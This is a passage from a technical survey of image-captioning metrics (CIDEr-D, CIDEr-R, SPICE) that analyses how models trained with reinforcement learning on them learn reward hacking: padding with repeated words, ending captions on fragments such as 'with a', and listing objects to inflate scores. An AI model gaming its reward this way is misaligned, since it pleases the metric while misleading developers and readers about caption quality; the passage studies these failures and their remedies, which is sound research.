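A model can avoid the length penalty by repeating words only until the caption is as long as the reference, so CIDEr-D also clips the counts. In the numerator, an n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. The denominator keeps the full count, so a repeated word still makes the caption's vector longer. The caption with "dog" three times gets credit for one, and its similarity is 9 / (9.85 × 5) = 0.18, half of what it would have been without the repetition.

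With all three changes, the formula for each n-gram length is

CIDEr-Dₙ(c) = (10/m) Σⱼ exp(−(l(c) − l(sⱼ))² / 2σ²) × min(gₙ(c), gₙ(sⱼ))·gₙ(sⱼ) / (‖gₙ(c)‖ ‖gₙ(sⱼ)‖)

where l is the number of words in a sentence and min takes the smaller of the two weights for each n-gram. The average over the four lengths is the same as before. In the frisbee example, both references are one word longer than the caption and no count needs clipping, so the score only falls from 438 to 432. The code in RL4LMs applies the clipping to raw counts, which agrees with how Vedantam and colleagues describe it in words. Their formula divides the counts by sentence totals first, so taken literally it would clip proportions.

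COCO's evaluation server adopted CIDEr-D and removes punctuation before scoring. Vedantam and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.94 between CIDEr-D and the original CIDEr. This suggests that CIDEr-D's defences against gaming make little difference to ordinary captions, but it doesn't test how well they work against a model trained to raise the score. Rennie and colleagues soon found that captions could still score higher by ending in fragments such as "with a".

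### Longer captions and fewer references

The length penalty suits COCO, whose references average 10.5 words with a standard deviation of 2.2. A ten-word caption rarely differs from any of them by more than five words. The penalty's six-word margin is much stricter for longer references, because the penalty depends only on the difference in word count, regardless of sentence length.

If a caption has 12 words and its reference has 38, the penalty for the 26-word difference multiplies the score by 0.00008. If the model pads the caption to 32 words, the factor rises to 0.61, about 7,000 times as large. Clipping lowers the similarity when words are repeated, but even if padding cut the similarity to a quarter, the padded caption would score well over a thousand times more than the short one. Near the starting point, each additional word roughly doubles the factor, whatever the word is. Good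 new content would score higher still, but a model that cannot produce it can still raise its score by repeating words.

Dos Santos and colleagues trained a captioning model on about 38,000 images from #PraCegoVer, their dataset of Instagram posts whose authors added a description in Portuguese for people with visual impairments. Each image has one reference, and the references average 37.8 words with a standard deviation of 26.8. After two passes of cross-entropy training and fifteen of SCST on CIDEr-D, the model produced captions about as long as the references but full of repeated words. For an aerial photograph of a toll plaza, it produced (in translation) "aerial aerial aerial photo of the city of Florianópolis showing houses houses" and then named houses four more times.

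The same thing happened to a lesser degree on COCO when dos Santos and colleagues kept only the longest reference for each image and left out images whose longest reference was of middling length. A model trained on this subset wrote "a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror". Dos Santos and colleagues attribute the problem to having a single reference as well as to varied lengths. The comparison does not fully separate the two causes, because keeping the longest reference also raised the average length from 10.6 to 13.7 words. It is still plausible that the number of references matters, because a caption of middling length is close to most of five references, whereas with one reference the model has to match a length it cannot predict from the image.

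Their alternative, CIDEr-R, keeps the clipping and replaces the Gaussian factor with two new penalties. The length penalty divides the difference by the length of the reference:

Pen_L = exp(−(l(c) − l(s))² / l(s)²)

The repetition penalty, Pen_R, has a factor for each distinct word in the caption. If the reference also contains the word, the factor is 1 / (1 + the difference between the two counts). If it doesn't, the factor is 1 / (the word's count in the caption). Pen_R is the product of these factors, raised to the power 1 / l(c). CIDEr-R combines the repetition and length penalties as Pen_R^0.8 × Pen_L^0.2, with weights that dos Santos and colleagues found by random search. For the 12-word caption and the 38-word reference, Pen_L^0.2 is 0.91, compared with a length penalty of 0.00008 in CIDEr-D, so the model no longer has much to gain from padding.

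They trained the same model on each metric, three times per dataset. The average scores were:

| Dataset | Trained on | CIDEr-D | CIDEr-R | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | CIDEr-D | 120.5 | 121.6 | 27.7 |
| COCO | CIDEr-R | 116.2 | 124.2 | 26.8 |
| COCO subset, one reference | CIDEr-D | 97.9 | 101.0 | 16.7 |
| COCO subset, one reference | CIDEr-R | 93.5 | 110.5 | 15.6 |
| #PraCegoVer, at most 20 words | CIDEr-D | 9.5 | 10.2 | 7.9 |
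| #PraCegoVer, at most 20 words | CIDEr-R | 10.9 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| #PraCegoVer, about 63,000 images of all lengths | CIDEr-D | 4.7 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| #PraCegoVer, about 63,000 images of all lengths | CIDEr-R | 3.3 | 12.6 | 5.0 |

As usual, each reward did best on its own metric, except on the set with at most 20 words, where training on CIDEr-R gave a higher CIDEr-D score than training on CIDEr-D. METEOR scores fell on every dataset in the table, but dos Santos and colleagues give this little weight because they think METEOR correlates weakly with human judgement.

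They did not have people rate the trained models' captions, so the case for CIDEr-R as a reward rests mostly on samples. Those samples look better. The CIDEr-R model described the cat as "a cat sitting in front of a mirror" and the toll plaza as an aerial photo of a city with a blue sky. But its captions are shorter, which may be a loss for readers who rely on them, and they are not obviously more accurate. The CIDEr-R model placed the toll plaza in Brasília and the CIDEr-D model placed it in Florianópolis, so at least one was wrong.

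It is also uncertain how much of the repetition CIDEr-D caused, because captioning models sometimes repeat themselves before any reinforcement learning. Melas-Kyriazi, Han and Rush (2018) found this in *Training for Diversity in Image Paragraph Captioning*, which studied descriptions of five to eight sentences. Human paragraphs in their data repeated an average of 0.62 three-word sequences, while paragraphs from a model trained only with cross-entropy repeated 25.9. For one photograph of a skateboarder, the model wrote the same sentence about a black shirt and black pants seven times.

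In this case the reward worked against repetition. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues penalized any word that would complete a three-word run already in the paragraph, lowering its probability. This raised CIDEr from 12.9 to 22.7 without further training, and they attributed the especially large gain to clipping. SCST on a CIDEr-based reward without this penalty reached only 13.8, which they explained by the model's greedy captions being too repetitive to make a useful baseline. When they applied the penalty during SCST, CIDEr rose to 30.6.

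That looks more like a failure of training than like reward hacking, since less repetitive paragraphs would have scored higher. There is also a hint of reward hacking, because with the control in place, paragraphs repeated an average of 0.67 three-word runs before SCST and 3.70 after it. The #PraCegoVer case fits reward hacking better, because the length penalty there rewards extra words so heavily. But CIDEr-R removes that incentive and also penalises repetition directly, so comparing the two rewards cannot show which change mattered.

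Current general-purpose models write captions so long that CIDEr is nearly useless even for measurement. *X-Fusion* (2025) compared COCO's human captions with long captions generated by InternVL and got a CIDEr score of 0.00001. Long references do not solve the problem. In *ReflectCAP* (2026), captions by GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B score around 4 on a dataset with long human references.

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, tested three models that write captions of about ten words on DOCCI, a dataset with one reference of 136 words on average per image. All three had a CIDEr score of 0.00. Further training made their captions between two and nearly four times as long, and a separate measure of how well they covered the objects, attributes and relations in the references rose by about 10 to 16 points, but CIDEr stayed between 0.00 and 0.51. They suggest that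 the scores are low because longer references contain more n-grams to mismatch. If they used the standard CIDEr-D code, the length penalty alone would explain the zeros, since a difference of 125 words multiplies the score by less than 10⁻⁹⁰. With references like these, SCST on CIDEr-D would get almost no training signal, because the sampled caption and the greedy caption would both score zero.

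## Captions that stop in mid-phrase

CIDEr-D's length penalty also causes trouble on COCO, where the references are short and similar in length. Models trained on CIDEr-D often end a caption on a fragment such as "with a" or "on a", which raises the score by matching a little more of the reference and bringing the caption closer to the reference's length. Vedantam and colleagues designed the metric's defences against captions that repeat likely words, but these fragments don't rely on repetition.

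### Why a fragment raises the score

Suppose an image has the reference "a man riding a wave on a surfboard", and the model generates "a man riding a wave". The caption is three words shorter than the reference, so the length penalty multiplies its score by 0.88. Adding "on a" leaves it one word short and raises the factor to 0.99.

The two extra words also add six n-grams of two to four words, and the reference contains all of them: "wave on", "on a", "a wave on", "wave on a", "riding a wave on" and "a wave on a". IDF gives common phrases little weight, so "on a" contributes almost nothing. But the other five include "wave" and occur mostly in captions of surfing photographs, so their IDF is fairly high. Clipping makes no difference, because none of the six occurs more often in the caption than in the reference.

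To put numbers on this, let "a" and "on" have an IDF of 0 and the other words have equal IDFs. As in the frisbee example, let all longer n-grams of the same length have the same IDF. Everything in both captions also occurs in the reference, so the similarity at each length is the square root of the share of the reference's n-grams that the caption contains:

| Length of n-gram | "a man riding a wave" | The same with "on a" |
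|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4: 0.87 | 3 of 4: 0.87 |
| 2 | 4 of 7: 0.76 | 6 of 7: 0.93 |
| 3 | 3 of 6: 0.71 | 5 of 6: 0.91 |
| 4 | 2 of 5: 0.63 | 4 of 5: 0.89 |

The average rises from 0.74 to 0.90. With the length penalty, the score rises from 653 to 887 on the tables' scale, and about two thirds of the increase comes from the better matches. CIDEr-R, the variant by dos Santos and colleagues, would not prevent this, because the same two words raise the product of its two penalties from 0.87 to 1.00.

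The fragment can also help against references that don't contain "on a". The reference "A surfer rides a big wave near the shore" shares only "wave" and "a" with the caption. Adding "on a" keeps those matches and raises the length factor from 0.80 to 0.95.

A model stops just before the noun because it has to guess the noun, and a wrong guess scores lower than leaving it out. "A man riding a wave on a surfboard" would score 1,000, the fragment ending at "a" scores 887, and "A man riding a wave on a beach" scores 810. With these weights, naming an object improves the expected score only if the model has at least a 41% chance of choosing the right one. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that, in the captions of a model with this fault, 89.8% of the unfinished endings stopped on "a".

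### Counting the end token

Rennie and colleagues had already solved the problem in 2016, in the appendix to their paper on self-critical sequence training (SCST). They reported that sentence fragments dominated the gains in CIDEr-D, despite the metric's safeguards against gaming, until they counted the end token as a word in the reward.

Counting the end token means adding it to the end of the caption and of every reference before extracting n-grams. The token alone has no effect on the score, because every reference contains it and its IDF is therefore zero, but longer n-grams that include it do affect the score. People almost never end a caption on "a", so "a" + end token and "on a" + end token occur in hardly any references. Their IDF is close to the maximum, which is log 113,000 = 11.6 for COCO's usual training set of about 113,000 images. By comparison, an n-gram that occurs in the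 references of 2,000 images has an IDF of 4.0. The unfinished ending therefore adds unmatched n-grams with about three times that weight, which make the caption's vector much longer and lower its similarity to the references.

With that threefold weight, the scores against the surfboard reference are:

| Caption | End token not counted | End token counted |
|---|---|---|
| "a man riding a wave" | 653 | 560 |
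| "a man riding a wave on a" | 887 | 585 |
| "a man riding a wave on a beach" | 810 | 720 |
| "a man riding a wave on a surfboard" | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Once the end token counts, even the wrong noun scores higher than stopping at "a". The fragment still scores 25 points more than the short complete caption against the first reference, but that reference favours the fragment most. Against a second reference, "a surfer riding a wave", the complete caption scores 525 and the fragment 244, because the complete caption ends the same way as the reference. Averaged over both references, adding "on a" lowers the score from 542 to 414, whereas it would raise the score from 514 to 601 if the end token were not counted.

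Hu and colleagues explain the remedy differently. They write that the end token has a higher weight than function words such as "a". This is true of longer n-grams that contain it, but not of the token alone, because its IDF is zero, the lowest possible value. Their experiments support this reading. They varied separately whether the reward counted the token and whether the references used to calculate IDF contained it, and fragments disappeared only when both conditions held.

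Captions still stopped in mid-phrase when the reward counted the end token but the IDF calculation left it out. Code that treats unseen n-grams as very rare would give the token the highest possible IDF, so it would far outweigh any function word. The fragments probably remained because "surfboard" + end token would then have the same IDF as "a" + end token. The reward would penalize ending on "a" no more than ending on any other word that the references do not end on.

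*Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (Phan, Henter and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in captions for short videos, such as "a woman is talking to a". Adding the end token to the references solved it there too.

### How common unfinished endings became

Many researchers did not use this remedy. Guo and colleagues trained two captioning models with SCST on CIDEr, one with attention (which lets a model focus on different parts of the image for each word) and one without. Unfinished endings appeared in 43.7% of captions from the model with attention and 46.4% from the model without it. Neither model had produced any after cross-entropy training. Guo and colleagues attributed the unfinished endings to a bias in the reward and did not mention counting the end token.

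They then removed the fragments and scored the captions again. They also tried two ways of preventing fragments during training, described below. The CIDEr scores were:

| Training | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.8 | 95.1 |
| SCST | 101.8 | 105.7 |
| SCST, fragments removed afterwards | 96.1 | 100.8 |
| With the 4-gram constraint | 96.7 | 102.0 |
| With the language-model constraint | 99.4 | 105.9 |

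SCST had raised the simpler model's score by 12.0 points, and removing the fragments took away 5.7 of them. The model with attention lost 4.9 of the 10.6 points it had gained. Nearly half of the apparent improvement therefore came from words that add no information.

The other metrics did not expose the problem because the fragments raised them too. After SCST, the simpler model's METEOR score rose from 24.2 to 24.6, but without the fragments it was 23.9, lower than before reinforcement learning. Removing the fragments also lowered BLEU and ROUGE.

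Guo and colleagues' remedy is to restrict which words the model can choose. They collected every run of three or four words that occurred at least five times in the training captions. In the four-word version, the model can choose a next word only if it forms one of these runs with the three words before it. This reduces the choice from more than 9,000 words to 56 on average. People hardly ever end a caption after "with a", so the model can't stop there either. Guo and colleagues also sampled ten captions at a time and trained only on the one with the highest reward.

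The four-word constraint eliminated unfinished endings and made training almost twice as fast. With attention, it lowered CIDEr by 3.7 points compared with ordinary SCST, but the model still scored 1.2 points higher than SCST with the fragments removed. The three-word version did slightly worse than SCST with the fragments removed.

Their other remedy uses a small language model trained on the COCO captions. The captioner can use a word only if the language model gives it a high enough probability. The minimum is 0.005% for the first word and doubles with each further word, reaching 2.6% by the tenth, so the constraint is strictest near the end of the caption, where the fragments occur. With attention, this version scored 105.9 with no unfinished endings, slightly more than ordinary SCST, which did produce them.

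Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to compare captions for 200 images. The volunteers saw each image with one caption from ordinary SCST and one from the model with the four-word constraint, in random order. In 1,000 judgements, they preferred the constrained model 400 times and SCST 251 times, and found the two about equal 349 times.

The preference is clear, but perhaps smaller than expected given that more than two fifths of the SCST captions were unfinished. Guo and colleagues did not report separate results for those captions, so the comparison does not show how much the fragments bothered readers. The constraint and the training on the best of ten samples may also have changed the rest of the captions.

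### Reward hacking under its own name

Li, Chen and Liu (2019), in *Meta Learning for Image Captioning*, called these endings reward hacking. Their explanation, similar to the derivation above, is that adding common phrases to a short caption avoids the length penalty and matches some n-grams. They showed that such captions could outscore human ones. The model caption "a red fire hydrant in the snow with a" scored 257, while the human caption "a fire hydrant and sign covered in snow" scored 210. Another model caption, "a little girl holding a cat in a of a", scored 148, against 139 for a human one.

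Li and colleagues changed both the reward and the training method. They added SPICE to CIDEr, expecting SPICE to penalise a dangling "with a" as a relation that matches nothing in the references. But in one of their examples, a model trained on the combined reward still wrote "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink in a".

Their main remedy is to keep training on human captions during reinforcement learning. Adding the two losses together did not fix the example caption, which then ended "and a sink and a". They then turned to meta-learning, a family of methods for finding parameters that adapt well to several tasks. For each update, the method takes two separate trial steps, one to make human captions more probable and one to raise the reward. It measures the gradient of each loss after its own trial step, then returns to the starting parameters and updates them with a weighted sum of the two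 gradients, in which the human-caption task has a weight of 0.1.

The model trained this way wrote "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a shower". Its CIDEr score was 121.0, compared with 120.4 for reinforcement learning alone on the same combined reward, so continued training on human captions did not lower the score. But Li and colleagues did not count unfinished endings before and after, and they collected no human ratings, so a single completed caption is their only direct evidence that the method prevents this failure. They also did not test the much simpler remedy of counting the end token.

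### The effect on published comparisons

Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of leaving out the end token. They trained a Transformer captioning model with cross-entropy from four random starting points, then continued each run with SCST twice, once counting the end token and once leaving it out. The average CIDEr-D score on the test images was 128.9 with the token and 130.9 without it. Leaving it out raised the score in all four runs, by 1.6 to 2.8 points.

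Without the token, 49.6% of the captions ended mid-phrase. The share rose during training and levelled off at about half. When Hu and colleagues removed the fragments, the average score fell to 127.3, 1.6 points below that of the models trained with the token. Leaving out the token therefore seems to have made the rest of the captions slightly worse too, possibly because these models stop at "on a" where the others name the object.

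They found similar gains when they retrained three published systems:

| System | Token counted | Token left out |
|---|---|---|
| AoANet (2019) | 127.6 | 131.0 |
| X-Transformer (2020) | 131.8 | 133.5 |
| ExpansionNet (2022), several models combined | 143.7 | 145.3 |

Trained without the token, AoANet scores within a point of X-Transformer, which came out a year later and was trained with it. Readers can therefore mistake the effect of an undocumented setting for a year's progress in model design.

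To see how common the setting was, Hu and colleagues classified 25 systems published between 2018 and 2022, mostly by reading their code. Twelve counted the token, eight left it out and five were unclear. All eight that left it out date from 2020 or later, and eight other systems from those years counted it. Reused code may have helped spread the setting, since Hu and colleagues list the same code repository for two of the eight that left the token out.

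These differences make published rankings unreliable. M2, one of the systems that left out the token, had a published score of 131.2, compared with 129.8 for AoANet, which counted it. The 1.4-point difference is smaller than any of the gains Hu and colleagues got from leaving the token out, so the two scores cannot show which model is better.

COCO's evaluation server could not correct for this. The server that Chen and colleagues describe receives finished captions as plain text and compares their words with the references. The end token exists only inside the captioning model, so the server treats "with a" at the end of a caption as two more words to match. Counting the end token in the training reward gives better captions, but it makes the reward slightly different from the score that decides the model's rank.

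When Guo and colleagues submitted captions to the server, ordinary SCST got a CIDEr score of 109.3, although 72.7% of its captions were unfinished. The versions with the four-word and language-model constraints had no unfinished captions but scored lower, at 104.7 and 104.3. Researchers who knew about the problem had to choose between a better rank and better captions, and those who did not know would prefer the code with the higher score.

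Nor can readers reliably detect the problem from the examples in a paper. About half of the captions from an affected model are complete, and authors choose which ones to print. This is why Hu and colleagues had to inspect code. They suggest that papers publish a short signature describing their SCST settings, which their Python library, *SacreEOS*, can generate. The signature records:

- whether training counted the end token, and how it initialised the IDF values
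- the reward metric and its settings, such as the longest n-gram and the width of CIDEr-D's length penalty
- the type of baseline and the number of captions sampled per image
- the version of the library

The library can also calculate the reward, in which case it generates the signature automatically. Researchers can instead create a signature for existing code by answering questions about it, but its accuracy then depends on their answers. The library's demonstration trains a small captioning model with and without the end token in the reward. In the sample output, the model trained with the token produces no unfinished endings, and the one trained without it produces 531. The library has no default for the end token because Hu and colleagues did not want to declare either practice correct when so many published systems used each.

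### Later work

SCST is still in use, for example in *HIMEC* (2026), another system that describes changes between remote-sensing images.

Papers on newer training methods still need to report how the reward treats the end token. Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, replaced SCST with GRPO and kept CIDEr as the reward. GRPO scored 100.0 on COCO and SCST 97.6, and leaving out the token can produce a difference of about that size. Liang does not report whether the reward counted the token or how many captions were unfinished. If both methods used the same reward code, the comparison between them is fair in that respect, but comparing either score with another paper's would be risky. SCST also raised CIDEr by 13.3 points while SPICE stayed at 16.4. Unfinished endings could explain this, but so could other changes in wording.

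Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva lengthened captions with training that only makes the end token less probable at the point where the model's own caption stopped. It uses no reward for content. They compared this training with forbidding the end token when the model is in use, and had GPT-4 rate the captions for coherence from 1 to 5. On one dataset, forbidding the token lowered PaliGemma's average rating from 3.59 to 1.89, while the training lowered it only to 3.25.

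## How SPICE scores a caption, and why training on it produces repetition

SPICE scores a caption on the objects, attributes and relations it names, without regard to n-grams or caption length. Anderson and colleagues reasoned that a person judging a caption might check each claim it makes. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" makes six claims: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and the girl is on top of it. A caption whose claims are all true should score well however it is worded. SPICE's rankings of captioning systems matched human rankings much better than CIDEr's did, which made SPICE an attractive reward.

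### From a sentence to tuples

The first step is a dependency parse, which identifies how the words of a sentence relate grammatically. In the example, the parser marks "young" as an adjective modifying "girl".

A second program turns the parse into a scene graph, a network with objects as its points, attributes attached to them and relations as the links between them. SPICE adapts this program from Schuster, Krishna and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Semantically Precise Scene Graphs from Textual Descriptions for Improved Image Retrieval*, who built it to search for images that match a detailed description. Before it extracts anything, the program tidies the parse in three ways:

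- It turns phrases such as "a lot of" into modifiers, so that "both of the cars" gives the same result as "both cars".
- It replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for. In "a bed with a pillow on it", the pillow is on the bed. Schuster and colleagues tested this step on 200 descriptions containing pronouns, and it was right 88.5% of the time.
- It deals with plurals. The original program makes three copies of "man" for "three men". SPICE keeps one man and records "three" as an attribute, so a wrong number counts as a single error.

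SPICE then uses nine patterns to pick out the content, covering adjectives, verbs with and without an object, sentences with "is", prepositional phrases, possessives, passives and clauses that modify a noun. Anderson and colleagues added a rule that every noun becomes an object, even if the parser finds nothing connected to it. The rule keeps SPICE from missing objects, but it also lets a noun earn credit in a sentence that makes no sense.

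The last step lists the contents of the graph as tuples of one, two or three elements. The tennis caption gives (girl), (court), (girl, young), (girl, standing), (court, tennis) and (girl, on top of, court).

SPICE parses each reference in the same way and merges the results into one graph, combining objects whose names are synonyms. The merged graph doesn't record how many annotators mentioned something, so, unlike in CIDEr, a phrase that all five used counts no more than one that a single annotator used.

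Each kind of object also appears only once in a graph. "A red bus next to a blue bus" becomes one bus that is both red and blue. If one annotator mentions a man in a hat and another mentions a different man on a bicycle, the merged graph has one man with a hat and a bicycle.

### The score

Two tuples match if their words have the same dictionary form, as "stands" and "standing" do, or if WordNet, a database of English word meanings, lists them as synonyms. Every element has to match. If m is the number of matches, c the number of tuples in the caption and s the number in the merged references, then

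precision P = m / c

recall R = m / s

SPICE = 2PR / (P + R) = 2m / (c + s)

The last expression is the F-score, which is high only if precision and recall are both reasonably high.

Suppose the tennis image has two references, "a young girl on a tennis court" and "a girl in a white dress holds a racket". The first gives the tuples (girl), (girl, young), (court), (court, tennis) and (girl, on, court). The second adds (dress), (dress, white), (racket), (girl, in, dress) and (girl, hold, racket), making ten in total. Four of the caption's six tuples match. The other two fail because neither reference includes standing and "on top of" does not match "on". Precision is 4/6 = 0.67, recall is 4/10 = 0.40, and the score is 8/16 = 0.50.

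Real scores are lower. On COCO, they are typically between 0.15 and 0.20 with five references and between 0.03 and 0.07 with forty, according to the notes Anderson published with the code, which appear in Ecosyste.ms' software directory entry *Semantic Propositional Image Caption Evaluation*. Many papers multiply SPICE by 100, so 0.20 appears as 20. Scores fall with more references because each one adds tuples that a single short caption can't cover. In the 2015 COCO captioning competition, which used forty references, human captions scored 0.074 and the best entry scored 0.064.

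### What the tuples leave out

Word order doesn't affect a SPICE score as long as the parser finds the same relations. When Kilickaya and colleagues moved the boat and the lake to the front of the sentence in their canoe example, the CIDEr score fell sharply but the SPICE score stayed at 0.40.

SPICE copes less well with changes of vocabulary, even though it matches synonyms. In one example from Kilickaya and colleagues, the score fell from 0.40 to 0.00 when "guy" replaced "man" and "vest" replaced "jacket". They attribute the drop to either the parser or the synonym matching. The parser probably misread the sentence, because the caption and the reference both still mention a lake, which should have produced a match even if the synonym matching failed. In another of their examples, the parser treated "swimming" as an object and "dog" as an attribute.

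Because a tuple must match completely, one wrong word can lower the score sharply. If the tennis caption said "boy" instead of "girl", four of its six tuples would contain the wrong noun, and the score would fall from 0.50 to 0.25. Anderson and colleagues chose not to give partial credit because relations such as "in" and "on" are so common that they arguably deserve none when the objects are wrong. But a relation between the right objects also gets no credit if it is worded differently, such as "on top of" instead of "on".

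SPICE is also poor at detecting specific mistakes. Kilickaya and colleagues tested six metrics on 15,548 pairs of captions, each with one correct caption and a similar but incorrect one. SPICE gave the correct caption the higher score in 65% of pairs, the lowest rate of the six, compared with 81% for CIDEr. When the incorrect caption differed only in its setting, the rate for SPICE was 54%, barely better than chance.

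For training, the most important thing SPICE omits is fluency. When Anderson and colleagues introduced the metric in 2016, they warned that a system could game it with captions that represent only objects, attributes and relations and ignore other aspects of grammar. They assumed that captions would be well formed, and said that where this might not hold, an evaluation could add a measure of fluency, such as the sentence's probability under a language model. They left fluency out of SPICE because they preferred a simple, easily interpreted metric, though they thought a carefully tuned combination of metrics would probably model human judgement best.

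This omission may also explain why adding SPICE to the reward did not reliably prevent unfinished endings, which Li and colleagues had hoped it would penalise. A relation tuple needs two objects, and a fragment such as "with a" leaves the relation with only one, so the parser probably extracts nothing from it.

### When a guess pays

The formula shows how sure a model needs to be before it adds something to a caption. Suppose a caption has m matches among c tuples, and the model could add one more tuple with probability p of matching. The expected score rises if

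2(m + p) / (c + 1 + s) > 2m / (c + s)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves p(c + s) > m, or

p > m / (c + s) = SPICE / 2

A guess therefore raises the expected SPICE score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.2, which is typical for COCO, a chance above one in ten is enough.

For example, a caption with 8 tuples, 4 of which match, scores 8/40 = 0.20 against 32 reference tuples. Adding a matching tuple raises the score to 10/41 = 0.244, and adding a non-matching one lowers it to 8/41 = 0.195, so the gain is nine times the loss. The model could add one true detail and nine false ones and still score 10/50 = 0.20, though few readers would find the longer caption as good.

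The threshold is so low because the references contain many more tuples than a short caption can match. Recall is therefore lower than precision, and raising it improves the F-score most. If the same model added eight tuples, each with a one-in-four chance of matching, it would gain two matches on average and score 12/48 = 0.25, even though precision would fall from 50% to 37.5%.

The threshold also rises with the score. When a model has identified almost nothing in an image, its score is near zero, so nearly any guess raises the expected score. A wrong guess lowers the score more when the model has already described the image well, so the incentive to guess is strongest for the images it describes worst.

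A phrase usually adds several tuples at once, and the same rule applies to their average chance of matching. "With a dog" adds (dog) and a relation such as (man, with, dog). If (dog) has a 15% chance of matching and the relation 3%, the average is 9%, just under the 10% needed to raise the expected score when the current score is 0.2. Mentioning the dog without relating it to anything would raise it.

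Objects match far more often than relations. Anderson and colleagues scored captions from the 2015 competition separately on each type of tuple. Human captions scored 0.190 on objects, 0.054 on attributes and 0.023 on relations, and the best competition entry scored 0.176, 0.039 and 0.018. The safest way to raise SPICE is therefore to name more objects, and describing the relations between them matters much less.

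### Why repetition is free

A wrong tuple slightly lowers a caption's SPICE score, but repeating a tuple has no effect. Anderson and colleagues define a caption's tuples as a set, which contains each member only once. *Is My Automatic Audio Captioning System So Bad?* (Labbé, Pellegrini and Pinquier, 2022) describes the same step, saying that SPICE "binarizes" the list of tuples before computing the F-score, so each tuple is either present or absent. Anderson's code notes on Ecosyste.ms confirm that SPICE ignores repeated tuples.

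"A bus on a street" gives the tuples (bus), (street) and (bus, on, street). "A bus on a street with a bus on a street" gives the same three, plus perhaps (street, with, bus). The second half of the caption can therefore add at most one wrong tuple.

For a model to learn to repeat itself, something must first reward the longer caption. The lack of a penalty for repetition isn't enough. If a sampled caption repeats a phrase and scores the same as the greedy caption, the policy gradient gives it a weight of zero, so training makes it neither more nor less likely.

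The threshold for guessing probably supplies that reward. A model trained with cross-entropy usually stops after about ten words. When it continues, some of the extra phrases match a reference, and those that don't match lower the score much less than the matches raise it. Training on SPICE therefore makes the model less likely to stop. Once it has named everything it can guess with reasonable confidence, it has no good way to raise its score further, but continuing barely lowers the score. It then adds phrases that are probable under its language model, many of them about objects it has already named.

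Mentioning an object again can also raise the score, because a caption has to do so to add an attribute or a relation. "A bus on a street" followed later by "a city street" repeats (street) without penalty and adds (street, city), which may match the reference captions. Rewording can help too. SPICE counts "on a table" and "on top of a table" as two different relations, so a model that uses both gets two chances to match.

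### What training on SPICE produced

Liu and colleagues trained their captioning model on SPICE alone in 2016, the same year that Anderson and colleagues published their warning. They described the resulting captions as very detailed but often full of repeated phrases. The four examples they printed are each exactly 30 words long, the limit they set for all output in testing, and would presumably have been longer without it. The limit also explains why three of them stop mid-phrase, so these endings are a different problem from the fragments that CIDEr-D rewards.

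The model's caption for the fire engine begins "a red double decker bus on a city street". Parsing it by hand gives six tuples: (bus), (bus, red), (bus, double decker), (street), (street, city) and (bus, on, street). The references describe a fire truck and have about 25 tuples between them. Only (street) matches, so these nine words score about 2/31, or 0.065.

The remaining 21 words mention the bus and the street three more times each. They add perhaps two new relations, neither of which matches, and the score falls to 2/33 = 0.061. These words make up more than two thirds of the caption but lower its SPICE score by only 0.004, whereas CIDEr-D's length penalty would remove most of the caption's score.

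The extra words lowered the score slightly in this example, but they raised it in another, a photograph of a woman in a red coat crossing a street. Parsing that photograph's five references by hand gives about 22 tuples. The next table goes through the SPICE-trained model's caption phrase by phrase, and the last column shows what would happen if repeated tuples counted as wrong.

| Phrase | New tuples | Of which match | SPICE so far | If repeats counted as errors |
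|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a group of people walking down a street" | 3 | 2 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| "with a man on a street holding a traffic light" | 6 | 1 | 0.194 | 0.188 |
| "and a traffic light on a city street" | 2 | 1 | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| "with a city street" | 1 | 0 | 0.235 | 0.200 |

The actual parser may attach some phrases differently, but the pattern would be the same. The second phrase adds five unmatched tuples, including a man holding a traffic light. It still raises the score because one reference mentions a street light, and the bare noun "light" matches. The third phrase repeats the traffic light and the street without penalty, and its one new word, "city", matches the first reference. Only the last phrase lowers the score, by 0.007.

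By this count, the full 30 words score 0.235 and the first eight alone score 0.160, so training on SPICE would favour the 30-word caption even though the eight-word one is sensible and the longer one is bad.

A good caption, such as "A woman in a red coat crossing the street", would have scored higher than either. All six of its tuples match, giving a score of 12/28 = 0.43. Adding the man with the traffic light would lower the score slightly, because only one of the five new tuples would match, which is less than the 21% now needed to raise it. SPICE therefore ranks the best caption first here, but a model that can't produce that caption scores higher by rambling than by being brief.

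Liu and colleagues attributed the poor captions to SPICE's neglect of syntax. Anderson, in notes responding to their paper, attributed them to how SPICE treats repeated tuples, and suggested that the metric could easily be changed to penalise repetition. These explanations call for different remedies. The last column of the table suggests that a penalty on repeats would help but not be enough. With the penalty, the last phrase lowers the score by twice as much, yet the full caption still scores 0.200, well above the sensible beginning. Most of what is wrong with the second phrase is new material, which the penalty barely affects. The penalty would also unfairly lower the score of a caption that mentions two buses because the image contains two.

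Liu and colleagues wrote that people judged the SPICE-trained captions to be poor and that the captions also scored poorly on the other metrics, but they published no figures for either. They also did not report how much training had raised SPICE. The four examples fit what the formula predicts, but without the share of captions that repeated phrases, they don't show how common the problem was. After the experiment, Liu and colleagues dropped SPICE as a sole reward in favour of SPIDEr.

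### A detector that lists objects

If naming things is the safest way to raise SPICE, a program that only names things should score well. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) built such a program in *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*. It runs an object detector on the image and puts the names of the detected objects into a fixed sentence, such as "There is a tennis ball, court and person", without describing any attributes or relations.

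They restricted one version to the ten most common object classes in their data: man, person, tree, ground, shirt, wall, sky, window, building and head. They tested it on 1,076 images against three captioning models. It scored 0.11 on SPICE, while a model trained to write captions that distinguish similar images scored 0.10. The detector's captions were also shorter, averaging 6.4 words compared with 9.1. With 500 object classes, the detector scored 0.3 or more.

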